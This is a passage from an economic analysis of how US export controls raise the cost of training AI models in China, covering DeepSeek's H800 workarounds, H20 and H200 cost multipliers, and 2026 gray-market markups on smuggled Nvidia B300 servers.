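DeepSeek avoided splitting matrices across chips during training because Zhao and colleagues considered it inefficient on the slowed NVLink, and it saved enough memory elsewhere to manage without the technique. It also wrote a schedule called DualPipe, which feeds data into the stack of layers from both ends. A chip can work on one batch while it exchanges data for another moving in the opposite direction, so nearly all of the expert traffic happens while the chips are computing.

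The engineers also reduced the traffic by limiting each token to experts on at most four servers. A token crosses the network once for each server, and NVLink then passes it to the right chips inside. To reduce traffic further, the engineers sent tokens to the experts in FP8, which halved the volume compared with a 16-bit format, but kept the returning results in 16 bits for accuracy.

To move the data, DeepSeek set aside 20 of each H800's 132 processor units, called streaming multiprocessors. These units forwarded data, added up results and converted number formats, which left their fast multiplication circuits idle.

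### How much the slower link cost

The 20 units are about 15% of the chip's 132. If an H100 needed none of its units for communication, and speed rose in proportion to the number left for arithmetic, the run would take 132 ÷ 112 = 1.18 times as long on H800s as on H100s. This 18% penalty is probably an overestimate, because an H100 cluster also has to move tokens between the network and NVLink. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* attributes the loss to the chip's general design and asks manufacturers to add separate hardware for this work.

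V3's expert traffic did not fill the slowed NVLink. NVLink carried 160 GB/s, 3.2 times as much as each chip's 50 GB/s network connection, so a token could have used an average of 3.2 experts in each server it visited without extra delay. With eight experts spread over four servers, a token used an average of only two per server. The network was the tighter limit, and DeepSeek's eight 400-gigabit network cards per server are also standard in Nvidia's H100 servers. A faster NVLink might have saved almost no time for this model with this software.

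Faster links might have allowed a better design, though. For example, DeepSeek could have used matrix splitting to reduce the number of pipeline stages and shorten the bubble, which took up 2.06 seconds of each 19.9-second training step. If full-speed links had freed all 20 processor units and removed the bubble, the H800 run took about 31% longer than it would have on H100s. This is an upper limit, because no real cluster would save that much.

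A reasonable estimate is therefore that the H800's slower links add 0% to 18% to the chip-hours of a training run for a team as skilled as DeepSeek's, and perhaps 10% to 30% for a team with ordinary software in 2023. The range for the A800 is 0% to 9%. Every part of the cost rises with chip-hours, so at equal chip prices the cost of the whole run rises by the same percentage.

At DeepSeek's speed, the run of 10^26 operations would take about 72 million H800-hours and cost $144 million at $2 an hour. An 18% penalty would account for only about $22 million of that. The estimate assumes that DeepSeek's methods work as well on the roughly 33,000 chips needed to finish in 90 days as they did on 2,048. DeepSeek expected the overlap to hold as models grow if the ratio of computation to communication stays the same, but V3's training did not test this on that many chips.

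### What Chinese buyers paid

A large markup on the legal chips would have mattered more than their slower links. Inquirer Technology's *China's internet giants order $5 billion of Nvidia chips* (2023) cites an August 2023 Financial Times report that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about 100,000 A800s for $1 billion, or around $10,000 each. Smaller buyers probably paid more. Abachy reported that, according to distributors, the price of an A800 had risen by over 50% that year.

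Cottier and colleagues found that chips make up about 44% of the cost of a training run on average. A 50% rise in the chip price alone would therefore add about 22% to the total. Some of the price rise was probably not due to the controls, because American companies were also struggling to get AI chips.

A server with eight H800s sold for around 2 million yuan (roughly $285,000) at launch, according to The Standard's *New Nvidia AI chip to match Huawei on price*. That is about $36,000 per chip, including its share of the rest of the server. CSIS cites reporting by The Information that there was effectively no demand for large-scale smuggling while the A800 and H800 were on sale, which suggests that buyers found the legal chips good enough for the money.

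By 2024, rents for older chips were lower in China than in the United States. The Financial Times found that Chinese data centers charged about $6 an hour for a server with eight A100s, compared with about $10 in the United States, according to GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*. At equal utilization, a training run on those servers would have cost about 40% less in China. But these rents were for single servers, and a developer might not have been able to rent thousands of them together.

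The Chinese rent, which works out at $0.75 per A100-hour, also helps to check DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 per H800-hour. If an H800 cost the same per unit of FP16 speed, it would rent for about $2.40 an hour, so DeepSeek's figure is a little low but plausible.

### What the $5.576 million leaves out

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that the figure covers only the official training of V3 and excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The figure includes just $10,000 for post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. V3 learned part of its reasoning in that stage from one of DeepSeek's R1 models, and developing that model was a separate expense.

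The figure also covers the use of the chips but not their purchase. At the launch price, the cluster's 256 servers would have cost about $73 million. Zhao and colleagues put the cost of a network for 2,048 chips at about $9 million, which brings the hardware to $82 million. At the depreciation rate Cottier and colleagues used, that hardware would have lost about $4 million in value during the 57-day run. The $5.576 million is therefore a fair estimate of what the run itself cost, but a company without a cluster would have needed roughly fifteen times as much money to start.

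DeepSeek's total spending was far larger. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that the company had access to about 50,000 Hopper chips, and that its servers cost about $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to operate. DeepSeek shared this hardware with its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, which also used it for trading. These estimates rest partly on anonymous sources, and the article elsewhere claims only that hardware spending was well above $500 million.

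The $6 million headline figure is a sound measure of what one final training run cost. Patel and colleagues called it wrong, but it is wrong only if treated as the full cost of the model, and DeepSeek had not presented it that way.

### Whether scarcity paid for itself

V3's low cost led many commentators to conclude that the controls had failed, or had even helped Chinese developers by forcing them to become more efficient. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) had argued shortly before V3's release that better software can overcome limits on hardware. If such software saved more than the premium, the controls would have cost Chinese developers nothing overall.

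Good engineering does shrink the interconnect penalty. Zhao and colleagues attribute several of their choices to the H800's limits, including the four-server rule and the decision to avoid matrix splitting. In the single-layer example, going from no overlap to full overlap cuts the H800's disadvantage from 40% to 7%.

But V3's most famous saving, in computation per token, has little to do with the links. V3 needs 250 billion operations per token, while Llama 3.1 405B needs 2,448 billion, mainly because V3 uses only a few of its experts at a time. Slow links were, if anything, a reason to avoid this design, because spreading experts across servers creates heavy network traffic. The saving lets a developer reach a given level of ability with a smaller run, but it doesn't change the cost of a run fixed at 10^26 operations.

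Methods that make each chip work faster lower the cost of a fixed-size run, but American developers can use them too. DeepSeek published its methods and released much of the code, including its communication software. Patel and colleagues expected Western labs to copy any improvements almost immediately. The H100 test of the V3 design used the same kind of FP8 training, and the same software reached 1,233 trillion FLOP/s per chip on Nvidia's newer GB300. If a method cuts costs by 30% for everyone, a run that would have cost $118 million in China and $100 million in the United States now costs $83 million and $70 million, so the premium is still 18%.

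Many of these methods were also being developed before the controls or where they didn't apply. *Layered gradient accumulation and modular pipeline parallelism* dealt with communication between chips in 2021, over a year before the first rule. *MoE Parallel Folding* (2025) presents ways to divide mixture-of-experts models among H100s with full-speed links. According to Patel and colleagues, leading American labs had been training in FP8 for some time. CSIS concluded that US companies had already discovered some of DeepSeek's innovations privately, while others were new. Even Gupta and colleagues note that American university labs use similar techniques because they cannot afford enough good chips.

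It is hard to know whether DeepSeek would have found its new methods without the controls. High-Flyer had worked for years to make its computers faster because its trading depended on it, and it bought 10,000 A100s before any restriction applied. The controls may have directed this existing skill toward slow links. If they did speed up some discoveries, DeepSeek had an advantage until others adopted them, which could have temporarily offset part of the premium. The company would have had to keep the methods secret to cancel the premium permanently.

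Developers still need more chips even as training becomes more efficient. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, has argued that they spend the savings on training smarter models. DeepSeek's network design could have connected up to 16,384 chips, but Zhao and colleagues write that "policy and regulatory constraints" limited the cluster to just over 2,000. That cluster would take four years to complete the run of 10^26 operations at the speed they measured.

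## Chips with less computing power: the H20, and the later opening to the H200

When the October 2023 rule ended sales of the H800, Nvidia replaced it with the H20, which had full-speed links but only about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed. DeepSeek could hide the H800's slow links by moving data while its chips computed, and the links added at most about 18% to its chip-hours. Software can't make up for slower arithmetic in the same way, because a training run of 10^26 operations needs all of them on any hardware. At equal utilization, the same run takes 6.7 times as many chip-hours on H20s as on H100s.

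### Why the H20 runs models well but trains them poorly

A model with 70 billion parameters of 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. To generate one token for one user, a chip reads every parameter from its memory and does about two operations with each. Somala's *Ban the H20* gives a memory bandwidth of 4.0 terabytes per second for the H20 and 3.4 for the H100, so reading the model takes 17.5 milliseconds on an H20 and 20.6 on an H100. The arithmetic takes less than half a millisecond on either chip, so the H20 generates the token sooner.

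In training, the chip reads the parameters once and applies them to thousands of tokens. For a batch of 4,096 tokens, the forward pass takes at least 0.29 seconds of arithmetic on an H100 and 1.94 seconds on an H20. Reading the model still takes only about 0.02 seconds, so the H20's faster memory hardly matters.

Companies that run models for many users process tokens in batches, and in this example the H100 overtakes the H20 at about 44 tokens per batch. Long conversations favor the H20, though, because the chip must also read stored data about each user's earlier text. Somala puts typical utilization at about 10% when a chip generates text and 30% to 50% in training. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023), in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, expected the H20 to run language models over 20% faster than the H100.

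### What a run costs on H20s

In 2024, chip buyers outside the controls were mostly buying H100s, so that is the fairest comparison for the H20's first year. IFP puts the H20's price at $11,500. Its revenue and sales estimates for Nvidia, in IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), imply about $25,000 for an H100. The chip cost per trillion FP8 FLOP/s is then

H20: $11,500 ÷ 296 = $38.85

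H100: $25,000 ÷ 1,979 = $12.63

so the H20 costs 3.1 times as much for the same speed. At the reported H20 prices of $10,000 to $13,000, the ratio is between 2.7 and 3.5. Nvidia charged less than half as much for a chip with less than a sixth of the speed.

The ratio is about the same for whole servers. The Chinese brokerage Guosheng Securities estimated in March 2025 that a server with eight H20s cost 1.1 million yuan, or around $150,000. An H100 server costs about $328,000 if the rest of the server adds 64% to the price of its chips, as Cottier and colleagues assumed. The H20 server is again 3.1 times as expensive as the H100 server per unit of speed. Rental prices would be a useful check, but Gupta and colleagues found in late 2024 that none of the large American or Chinese cloud companies rented out H20s.

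The developer must also connect and power 6.7 times as many chips. An H20 server draws about 4.2 kilowatts and a Hopper server with full arithmetic speed 10.2, so the energy ratio is 6.7 × 4.2 ÷ 10.2 = 2.75. With the cost shares used earlier for servers, networking and energy,

0.71 × 3.08 + 0.19 × 6.69 + 0.10 × 2.75 = 3.7.

The networking term is probably too high, because an H20 produces results more slowly than an H100 and so could manage with a slower, cheaper network connection. If the developer spent no more on networking than it would for H100s, the multiplier would be 2.7. The H20 may also have higher utilization, because it spends less time waiting for data from other chips. But a cluster with nearly seven times as many chips has more failures and is harder to coordinate.

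By late 2025, an unrestricted developer could buy B300s, each with the FP8 speed of 15 H20s. With IFP's estimate of $530,000 for a B300 server, the same calculation gives a cost multiplier of 6.4, so a run that cost $91 million on rented B300s would have cost about $580 million on H20s. To finish it in 90 days at 35% utilization, a developer would have needed 124,000 H20s, in servers worth $2.3 billion. IFP estimates that Nvidia made about 1.46 million H20s in 2024 and 2025, so enough existed, but few companies could have bought 124,000 of them.

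Reinforcement learning reduces the penalty because the chips spend much of that phase generating text. Suppose a quarter of the operations go to reinforcement learning, and an H20 does that work as fast as an H100 running at 10% utilization. The developer needs only 3.6 times as many H20s as H100s, and the multiplier drops from 3.7 to 2.0. This is a best case, since reinforcement learning also includes ordinary training steps that the H20 does slowly.

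A company with several kinds of chips can avoid much of the penalty by running finished models on H20s and saving its H800s for training. Somala argued for banning the H20 partly because running models has become so important to AI progress.

### Did Tencent train a large model on H20s?

Gupta and colleagues claimed in *Whack-a-Chip* that the Chinese technology company Tencent had trained Hunyuan-Large, a mixture-of-experts model released in November 2024, on H20s.

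Gupta and colleagues cite the project's README, the introductory file that comes with the code, which they say explicitly names the H20 as the training chip. They also cite the training code itself, which uses a communication library that works only on Nvidia chips, a 16-bit number format that Nvidia introduced with the A100's generation, and a direct chip-to-chip transfer method that Nvidia limits to its data-center products. These features rule out many chips, but Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the code alone is not enough to tell an H20 from an A100 or H100.

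The released code may not be what Tencent used for the original training run. A copy of the README on Ecosyste.ms describes the software as a way for outside researchers and developers to fine-tune the model, which means training a finished model further on a smaller amount of data. The claim therefore depends mostly on the README's mention of the H20.

It is still plausible. A run the size of DeepSeek-V3's, about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, would take roughly 7,200 H20s for 90 days in a 16-bit format at 40% utilization, and Tencent could have afforded that many. But a successful run doesn't show that the H20 is cheap to train on. Gupta and colleagues put the chip's performance at three-quarters of the H100's, but its arithmetic speed is less than a sixth of the H100's. They are right that its 96 gigabytes of memory, against the H100's usual 80, let a developer split a model among fewer chips,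 which reduces communication between chips but not the amount of arithmetic.

### The Institute for Progress estimate for the H200

The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, so it removes most of the H20's penalty. IFP compared H200 and B300 clusters with the same total FP8 speed, both built from eight-chip servers.

| Per server | H200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|
| FP8 speed, petaFLOP/s | 16 | 36 |
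| Median cloud rent per hour | $22.58 | $41.24 |
| Maximum power, kilowatts | 10.2 | 15.1 |

Matching one B300 server takes 36 ÷ 16 = 2.25 H200 servers. The three ratios are

servers: 2.25 × 22.58 ÷ 41.24 = 1.23

networking: 2.25

energy: 2.25 × 10.2 ÷ 15.1 = 1.52

and the cost multiplier is

0.71 × 1.23 + 0.19 × 2.25 + 0.10 × 1.52 = 1.45.

A training run that costs $91 million on B300s would cost about $132 million on H200s, a premium that IFP rounds to 50%. Slightly more than half of the increase comes from networking, because the developer has to connect more than twice as many chips.

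IFP had earlier made a similar estimate for the B30A, a cut-down Blackwell chip that Nvidia wanted to sell to China. Trump declined to allow it. According to press reports, it would have had half the speed of a B300 at about half the price. IFP assumed that a B30A server would cost 55% as much as a B300 server, so two of them would cost 1.1 times as much, with twice the networking and 0.8 times the energy:

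0.71 × 1.1 + 0.19 × 2 + 0.10 × 0.8 = 1.24.

IFP rounded the B30A's figure down from 24% to about 20% and the H200's up from 45% to 50%, which makes the gap between the two chips look larger than it is.

IFP calls these high-level estimates, and the H200 result depends heavily on the price data. IFP used purchase prices for the B30A but rental prices for the H200. In IFP's own sources, an H200 server cost $400,000 to $500,000 in May 2025. With those prices and IFP's figure of $530,000 for a B300 server, the multiplier is 1.8 to 2.1. IFP guessed the $530,000 figure by multiplying the reported price of a single B300 by ten.

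The estimate also assumes that both chips achieve the same utilization. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that a model trained on B300s had a steady utilization of 21% of the chip's 16-bit peak, or about 470 trillion FLOP/s. That is only 1.4 times what DeepSeek achieved on H800s, counted the same way. If an H200 did no better than DeepSeek's H800s, the H200 run would be about 11% cheaper than one on B300s. In tests of Nvidia's own training software, however, GB300s ran 3.35 times as fast as H100s. A gap that large between the B300 and the H200 would raise the multiplier to 2.2.

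The first comparison is weaker evidence because it involves different models and teams. For H200s bought at American prices, a multiplier between 1.5 and 2 is reasonable.

### Older chips and number formats

IFP also gave figures for the A100 and for the V100, an older Nvidia chip that companies can export to China without a license. It lists an A100 server at 5 petaFLOP/s in FP16, $11.00 an hour and 6.5 kilowatts. A V100 server has 1 petaFLOP/s, rents for $3.76 and draws 3.5 kilowatts. Against a B300 in FP8, these inputs give

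A100: 0.71 × 1.92 + 0.19 × 7.2 + 0.10 × 3.10 = 3.0

V100: 0.71 × 3.28 + 0.19 × 36 + 0.10 × 8.34 = 10.0.

The A100's multiplier is too low because it assumes 5 petaFLOP/s, the server's peak with sparsity, which large training runs generally don't use. Without sparsity, the server's eight chips peak at 312 trillion FLOP/s each, or 2.5 petaFLOP/s in total. Correcting this doubles the A100's multiplier to 6.1, close to the H20's.

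The A100 and V100 lack FP8, so part of their disadvantage comes from the number format. If the B300 also trains in a 16-bit format, its speed halves, and the multipliers fall to 3.0 for the A100 and 5.0 for the V100. The H20 and H200 support FP8 and also lose half their speed when they switch to 16-bit, so their multipliers stay the same.

Chinese developers can legally buy the V100, which in principle caps the premium. But a 90-day training run would need about 295,000 of these chips, which date from 2017, and few sellers could supply even a small part of that order at the usual price.

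### How FP4 could widen the gap

Hopper chips can't do arithmetic in FP4, a format that triples the B300's speed. If developers could do all their training in FP4 without hurting the model, the H200's multiplier would rise from 1.45 to 4.4. If only half of the operations ran in FP4, the B300 would take two-thirds as long as it does without FP4, and the multiplier would be 2.2.

| Chip | B300 in FP16 | B300 in FP8 | B300 in FP4 |
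|---|---|---|---|
| B30A (never approved) | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| H200 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.4 |
| A100, without sparsity | 3.0 | 6.1 | 18 |
| H20 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 19 |
| V100 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 30 |

In the table, each restricted chip uses the same format as the B300, or the closest one it supports. The H20 and B30A figures are based on purchase prices and the others on rental prices, so small differences between rows mean little.

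Training in FP4 is difficult because each number can take only 16 values, and the rounding errors can make the model worse. Nvidia has trained a 12-billion-parameter model in its own version of the format with little loss of quality compared with FP8. Industry experts told IFP in late 2025 that AI companies were not yet getting FP4's extra speed in large training runs. OpenAI's GPT-OSS, for example, stores some of its parameters in 4 bits, but its training mixed them with more precise numbers, so the chips had to do the arithmetic in a slower format. IFP also noted that Google and Anthropic relied on chips that don't support 4-bit training.

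There is little public evidence that this changed in 2026. Beam's 470 trillion FLOP/s is less than 4% of the B300's FP4 peak. The utilization figure doesn't show which format the developers used, but if they used FP4, they got very little of its potential speed. Epoch AI found that earlier formats took three to four years to spread widely. At that pace, FP4 could become standard in about 2028, when many of the H200s sold in 2026 would still be in use.

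### What the terms of sale add

The US government takes a share of these sales, and the buyer may end up paying for it. If Nvidia passed the full 25% H200 tariff on to buyers, a server would cost about 15% more, since chips make up roughly 61% of its price. The multiplier would rise from 1.45 to 1.6. For the H20, the government's share was 15% of revenue. Nvidia would have had to charge 18% more for the chip to make up for it, raising the multiplier against the H100 from 3.7 to about 4.0.

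Nvidia might instead have accepted a lower profit to keep its Chinese customers. IFP found that the company earned less per silicon wafer from the H20 than from other chips, which suggests that it sometimes does this. Laboratory tests and the detour through the United States also added costs, but probably much less than the tariff did.

Waiting for Beijing's permission can be more expensive. At the depreciation rate Cottier and colleagues used, a chip loses about 15% of its value in six months, even if nobody uses it. The 2026 shortage may have offset this loss in market value, but the owner still couldn't train on the chip while waiting.

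### How many H200s arrived

Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress on July 14 that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 by mid-August and that a few other companies expected similar shipments. In November, Reuters still put the number at about 10,000 for each of several companies. AsiaOne reported that small numbers also came in through intermediaries and indirect routes.

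If "several" means four to six, the large internet companies received 40,000 to 60,000 H200s in total. That is at most 7% of the 879,000 chips BIS approved, although the approvals also covered AMD products.

Each company's US license allowed it up to about 100,000 H200s, but most of the chips had to stay outside mainland China, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Hong Kong, where they were supposed to stay, doesn't have enough electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. The servers for 100,000 H200s can draw up to 128 megawatts before cooling, and the 600,000 chips that Reuters' sources counted in Hong Kong would need about 765 megawatts.

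A company with 10,000 H200s could complete the run of 10^26 operations in about five and a half months, at 35% utilization in FP8, if it used the chips for nothing else. To finish in 90 days, it would need about 18,600 H200s, which is well within its US license but nearly twice as many as it had received.

### The argument over selling the H200

IFP opposed H200 exports, arguing in part that if the premium is only 50%, as it estimated, the Chinese government can afford to subsidize it and Chinese companies can build clusters as powerful as American ones. A higher premium would weaken this argument, and IFP based its estimate on rents, which give a lower multiplier than its purchase prices do. IFP also estimated that without exports or smuggling, the United States would acquire 21 to 49 times as much AI computing power from 2026 production as China. Unrestricted H200 sales could reduce that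 to between 1.2 and 6.7 times.

In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire also wanted to keep the controls. He calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power in 2026 than it could produce itself in a single year until at least 2028.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another Washington think tank, took the opposite view soon after the US began requiring a license for the H20 in April 2025. ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* argues that American chip companies need foreign sales to pay for research, and that cutting them off from China gives Chinese competitors a protected market. Nvidia had just reported a $5.5 billion loss from the H20 restriction. ITIF supports controls on chipmaking equipment instead, because China has fewer ways around them. It also describes the H20 as comparable to the H100,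 which is fair for running models but not for training them.

Jensen Huang similarly argued in April 2026 that giving up the Chinese market would be a disservice to the United States, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

The two sides disagree mainly about whether American chips would add to China's supply or replace Chinese ones. IFP expected them to add to the supply, because Chinese factories could not meet demand and Beijing would reserve part of the market for domestic producers anyway. ITIF argues that, in the longer term, sales lost by American companies help Chinese chipmakers improve.

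The events of 2026 did not settle the question, because few H200s reached China. They do count against one of McGuire's predictions. He thought Beijing was almost certainly refusing the H20 as a tactic to obtain better chips, but when Washington offered the H200, Beijing held back most of those too. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry. If so, the H200 may remain scarce in China even if Nvidia resumes shipments.

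## Smuggled chips and their markups

A Chinese company that can't get a legal H200, or wants a faster chip, can buy one smuggled in against US rules. Resellers offer these chips on a gray market in China, where selling them is not in itself illegal. The hardware is the same as an American developer's, so the whole premium on the run of 10^26 operations comes from the markup, which is the price of a server in China divided by its price in the United States. Based on sellers' quotes, the markup on a B300 server was 1.1 to 1.4 in late 2025 and about 5.5 in December 2026. Servers make up 71% of the unrestricted cost, so the premium on the whole run rose from under 30% to about 320%.

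### Prices from 2024 to December 2026

The gray market was small in 2023, while the A800 and H800 were still legal. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) lists smuggling cases from indictments and press investigations in 2024 and 2025, including some of the first large deals with both a known sale price and a list value. In one case, about 2,000 H100-class chips sold for $103 million, against a list value of about $50 million. In another, 4,800 chips sold for $230 million, against a list value of $180 million.

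The markups in these two cases, 2.1 and 1.3, differ because the American list values imply $25,000 per chip in the first case and $37,500 in the second. The Chinese prices are close, at about $51,500 and $47,900 per chip, and a third order, of 2,400 chips for $120 million, works out at $50,000. The $25,000 figure is about the price of a bare H100. With its share of the rest of the server, an H100 costs about $41,000. If the Chinese buyers were getting complete servers, the markup was only about 1.2.

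In July 2025 the Financial Times found servers with eight B200s selling for 3 to 3.5 million yuan ($420,000 to $490,000), about 50% above the American price. The Russian state outlet Sputnik (俄罗斯卫星通讯社), in *媒体：英伟达高端AI芯片在华黑市价格翻倍* (2026), repeats these figures as if they were new in June 2026. It seems to have mixed two reports together, because its other main figure, $1 billion of smuggled chips in three months, matches Epoch AI's description of the 2025 investigation.

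The B300's prices are the best documented. Reuters reported in April 2026 that a server cost about 7 million yuan, up from 4 million in late 2025 (*Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*, carried by The Standard). By June the Financial Times had found prices above 8 million yuan, according to Thubron in *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*. In *倒卖B300*, sources for the Chinese business magazine Caijing (财经杂志) quoted over 15 million yuan in September and over 17 million on October 10 for a server in stock in Shenzhen.

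Three reports give prices for Nvidia servers in China over the last few weeks. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, gave a price of $2.8 million on November 9. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, gave prices of up to $3.4 million, five to six times the American price. In early December, Fang (方, 2026), in *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元*, cited a South China Morning Post report of a $3 million price.

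| Date | Product | Price in China | US price | Markup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–2025 | H100-class chip, large orders | $48,000–52,000 | $25,000–41,000 | 1.2–2.1 |
| July 2025 | B200 server | $420,000–490,000 | $280,000–325,000 (implied) | 1.5 |
| Late 2025 | B300 server | $560,000 | $400,000–500,000 | 1.1–1.4 |
| April 2026 | B300 server | $0.8–1.0 million | $550,000 | 1.4–1.8 |
| June 2026 | B300 server | $1.1 million | $400,000–550,000 | 2.0–2.8 |
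| Early August 2026 | B300 server, delivery in 8–12 weeks | $1.35 million | $550,000 | 2.5 |
| September 8, 2026 | B300 server, delivery in 4–8 weeks | $1.5 million | $550,000 | 2.8 |
| September 2026 | B300 server in stock | $2.2 million | $550,000 | 4.1 |
| October 10, 2026 | B300 server in stock | $2.5 million | $550,000 | 4.6 |
| November 9, 2026 | B300 server | $2.8 million | $550,000 | 5.1 |
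| Late November 2026 | B300 server, highest quote | $3.4 million | $570,000–680,000 (implied) | 5–6 |
| Early December 2026 | B300 server | $3.0 million | $550,000 | 5.5 |

The American price of a server with eight B300s is uncertain. Reuters' sources put it at around $500,000 in late 2025 and $550,000 in April 2026, while the Financial Times used about $400,000. Differences in memory and network cards may explain part of the gap. In late 2025, smuggled B300s were 10% more expensive than American ones based on Reuters' figure, or 40% based on the Financial Times'. By the fall of 2026, the choice of figure no longer affects the overall conclusion.

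Prices of older and smaller products also rose. A server with eight A100s, a chip released in 2020, tripled in price to as much as $82,000 by June 2026, according to *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026). Thubron reports that the RTX 6000 Pro, a workstation card that AI startups like for its 96 gigabytes of memory, rose from about 50,000 yuan to as much as 130,000 yuan in the first half of the year.

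The A100 price is a useful check on the B300 price. Eight A100s cost $82,000 and peak at 2.5 petaFLOP/s in FP16, which works out to about $33,000 per petaFLOP/s. A B300 server at $1.1 million cost about $31,000 per petaFLOP/s in FP8, roughly twice the American price of about $15,000. In June 2026, then, Chinese buyers were paying roughly the same for training speed whether they bought a smuggled new server or a six-year-old design. Two separate groups of sellers would be unlikely to arrive at matching prices if the quotes were simply made up.

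### What a markup pays for

Each middleman takes a cut, but a single broker's share can be tiny. One broker told Caijing that he had agreed on a finder's fee equivalent to about 33,500 yuan per server, or 0.2% of the October price. The large profits went to trading companies outside China that could get the servers. Sellers also use brokers to shield themselves from competitors and informers.

Legal risk is a bigger cost. In March 2026 US authorities prosecuted Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, which builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In August prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people over illegal exports of high-end servers. Reselling restricted chips inside China is legal, according to Epoch AI, but Caijing warns that anyone who helps arrange an illegal import can be liable as an accomplice to smuggling. The Standard reports that many Chinese technology companies avoid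 keeping Nvidia hardware on their books because they fear US sanctions. Some rent from smaller firms, which charge for taking the risk.

A smuggled server also comes without Nvidia's service or support. How much that matters depends on how often the machines break. If a buyer lost one server in ten for lack of repairs, each of the remaining nine would effectively cost 11% more. The loss could be greater for a training run, because chips that share the work have to wait for one another and a single fault can stop many of them.

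Fraud also adds to the expected price. Caijing describes a buyer who paid over 8 million yuan for memory chips through an intermediary who disappeared with the money. Sellers face fraud too, from supposed customers who send forged bank records.

Part of the price difference is tax. China charges 13% value-added tax on general imports, and the September contract price in the table, 10.3 million yuan, includes tax. Without tax, the server cost about 9.1 million yuan, or $1.36 million, and the markup falls from 2.8 to 2.5. A Chinese buyer would pay the same tax on a legal import, so export controls didn't cause this part of the difference. Most of the other quotes are not marked as including or excluding tax.

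Scarcity accounts for the rest of the markup, and by late 2026 it was by far the largest part. Middlemen, legal risk, missing support and fraud were all present in 2025, when smuggled chips sold for at most about 1.5 times the American price. These factors therefore added no more than half the American price, or $275,000 on a $550,000 server. A price of $3 million leaves almost $2.2 million for scarcity and any increase in the risks since 2025.

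### Why prices jumped in 2026

Supply fell first. Industry sources told Reuters, in a story The Standard carried, that the market tightened after Liaw's prosecution in March. James attributes the June prices to the smuggling crackdown and a customs freeze. The dispute over the terms of H200 sales also pushed buyers toward the B300, because the H200 had seemed close to being legally available but did not arrive.

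Demand rose over the same months. MiniMax, Zhipu (also called Z.ai) and Alibaba's Qwen each reported that use of their models, measured in tokens, was as much as six to seven times higher in February and March than in December, according to a Morgan Stanley note cited by The Standard. Most of this computing goes to running finished models, so a developer who wants B300s for training has to outbid companies that can earn money from the same servers right away.

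There was also a worldwide chip shortage, which the controls did not cause. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* found that customers had already booked all the capacity coming online until August or September 2026, and that some companies were subletting parts of their clusters. But the American purchase price rose only 10% between late 2025 and April 2026, while the Chinese price rose 75%. Most of the increase in China therefore came from something specific to China.

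### Rental abroad as a ceiling on the markup

Until November 2026, a Chinese developer could usually rent B300s in another country without breaking US rules. Zuhair, in *China Tencent gains access to NVIDIA Blackwell AI chips*, cites a Bernstein analyst who thought companies might prefer to keep renting abroad even once they could buy H200s at home, because the rented chips were much faster.

This option limited what a sensible buyer would pay for a smuggled server. Suppose a company needs a server for three years. At the late-2025 rent of $41.24 an hour, three years cost

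3 × 8,760 × $41.24 ≈ $1.08 million.

The company should pay at most a little less than that for its own server, because it would also have to pay for electricity and space. This puts the ceiling on the markup at about 2. At the October 2026 rent of $7.72 per chip-hour, renting for three years costs $1.62 million and the ceiling rises to about 3. Some buyers will pay more because they need to keep their data in China or fear losing access to a foreign data center.

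The June price of $1.1 million, the August quote of $1.35 million and the September contract at about $1.5 million were all near or below this ceiling. But by September, quotes for servers in stock were far above it. The remote-access rule can't have caused that, because it took effect two months later. More likely, renting abroad had become difficult in practice. The ceiling holds only while there is capacity to rent, and by early November Downing found that overseas capacity was running short. Nvidia had also begun to require its cloud partners to keep 51% of their rentals for non-Chinese customers.

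The rule of November 19, which required a US license for large rentals to Chinese companies, seems to have widened the gap further. Fang reports that B300 rents inside China rose almost 10% after mid-November, while American rents fell about 7%. Chinese rents rose about 18% relative to American ones in a few weeks. Meanwhile, *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that sellers outside China offered thousands of B300s intended for data centers with Chinese customers. Jack Duhamel, president of the marketplace GPU Mart, attributed the surge in offers directly to the rule. If the rule lowers prices outside China and raises them inside, both changes increase the markup.

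Rents inside China had been surprisingly low before this. In April 2026 they reached 190,000 yuan a month on a one-year contract, or about $4.65 per chip-hour if the figure is for an eight-chip server. American rents had been $4.55 to $5.16 in late 2025. The chip-hours for the whole run would have cost about $82 million in China, about the same as in the United States, although the purchase markup had already reached 1.8.

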